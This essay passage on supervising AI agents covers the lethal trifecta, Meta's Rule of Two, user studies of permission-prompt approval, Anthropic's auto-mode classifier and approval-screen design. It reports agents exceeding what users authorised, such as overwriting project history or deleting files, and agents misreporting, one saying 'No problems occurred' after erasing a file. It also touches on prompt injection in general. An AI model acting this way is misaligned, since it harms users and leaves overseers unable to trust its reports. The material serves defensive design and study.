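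*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises users never to combine the three conditions behind leaks like EchoLeak: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A vendor can fix such a leak in its own product, but it can't protect users who combine tools from several vendors. The warning concerns data theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

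Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy input.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. The invoice assistant has all three because it reads outsiders' emails (A), uses company records (B) and makes payments (C). For a similar email assistant, Meta suggests removing A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, or removing B by running it without access to real data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. The invoice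 assistant has to read suppliers' emails and company records, so restricting payments is the practical choice.

An agent can satisfy both rules and still destroy data. Suppose a maintenance agent has full access to a company's production database but no internet connection, and reads only requests and records written by the company's staff. It has B and C but not A, and only one of Willison's three ingredients. An engineer asks it to delete every table unused for a year. The usage lookup for `supplier_accounts` returns an empty result, which the model misreads as proof that nobody uses the table, and the agent deletes it.

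No attacker was involved and no data left the company. Meta acknowledges that its rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. The company could have had the agent rename tables that seemed unused and let a separate process delete them a month later. Someone would probably have noticed by then that the supplier accounts were missing.

### How well people review actions

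*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions as they arise. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

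In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would.

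Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

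People who don't write software also approve actions they never requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that a model had not allowed. The third set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

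| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But in the group asked to approve each action, about a third also let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

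Knowing about the risks doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Users may also not notice their attention slipping, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people.

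Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce permission prompts. Wang and colleagues warn that each click permanently widens what the agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews and a survey that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

### What an approval screen should show

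Approval prompts often show a command without its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a shell script with several parts and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can change. A short command like `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can be just as uninformative, because it runs whatever the script contains.

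The screen should show which files or records will change, with the old and new contents side by side. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected such comparisons when reviewing code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without close review. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action, and distinguishing what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also suggest letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach at once.

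For the O'Brien payment, the harness should take the payee, account and amount directly from the tool call. It should show them beside the account on file and the amount on the purchase order, and show whether the company can reverse the transfer. The employee would then see €1,840 next to €1,480. If the screen showed only the call, the employee would have to open the invoice to find the error.

A summary by the same model is weak evidence because the model writes it from the same context as the action, so it will probably repeat the wrong amount or reflect the same planted instruction. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) note in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' cases continued as though nothing had gone wrong. One reported "No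 problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier so they can't sway its decisions. When engineers included those explanations and the tool results, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The agent's summary can still help a person find what to check, but the facts shown to that person should come from the harness and from records the agent can't edit.

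### The case for autonomy

Supervision takes time, and some people would rather do a task themselves than check every step, as one participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) remarked. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

A simplified calculation shows why constant checking can waste effort. Suppose a person checks the agent's work every k steps, each check takes c seconds, redoing a step takes r seconds, and a small fraction p of steps go wrong. An error occurs on average halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps. The time cost per step is roughly

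c/k + p × r × k/2

which is lowest when

k = √(2c / (p × r))

If a check takes 60 seconds, redoing a step takes 30 seconds and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval between checks is 20 steps. If only 0.1% of steps go wrong, it is about 63 steps. These intervals apply only if the agent can redo the work. A payment or an unrecoverable deletion needs a check beforehand, however rarely the agent makes mistakes.

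Fewer interruptions may also let people finish more work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. But those customers chose to use the mode, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure how valuable the changes are.

Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize told ReversingLabs that restricting agents also prevents them from finding and repairing their own security flaws. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt than add more approval steps. His argument is persuasive for failures that are visible and reversible, but an agent can't repair a database if no copy of the data survives.

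Some limits allow agents more autonomy because users don't have to constantly approve their actions. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, which leaves users more time to review each remaining one. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents with clear bounds, visible actions or reversible effects.

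Even users who dislike approval prompts may keep some of them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews pull requests on his behalf, because that work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.
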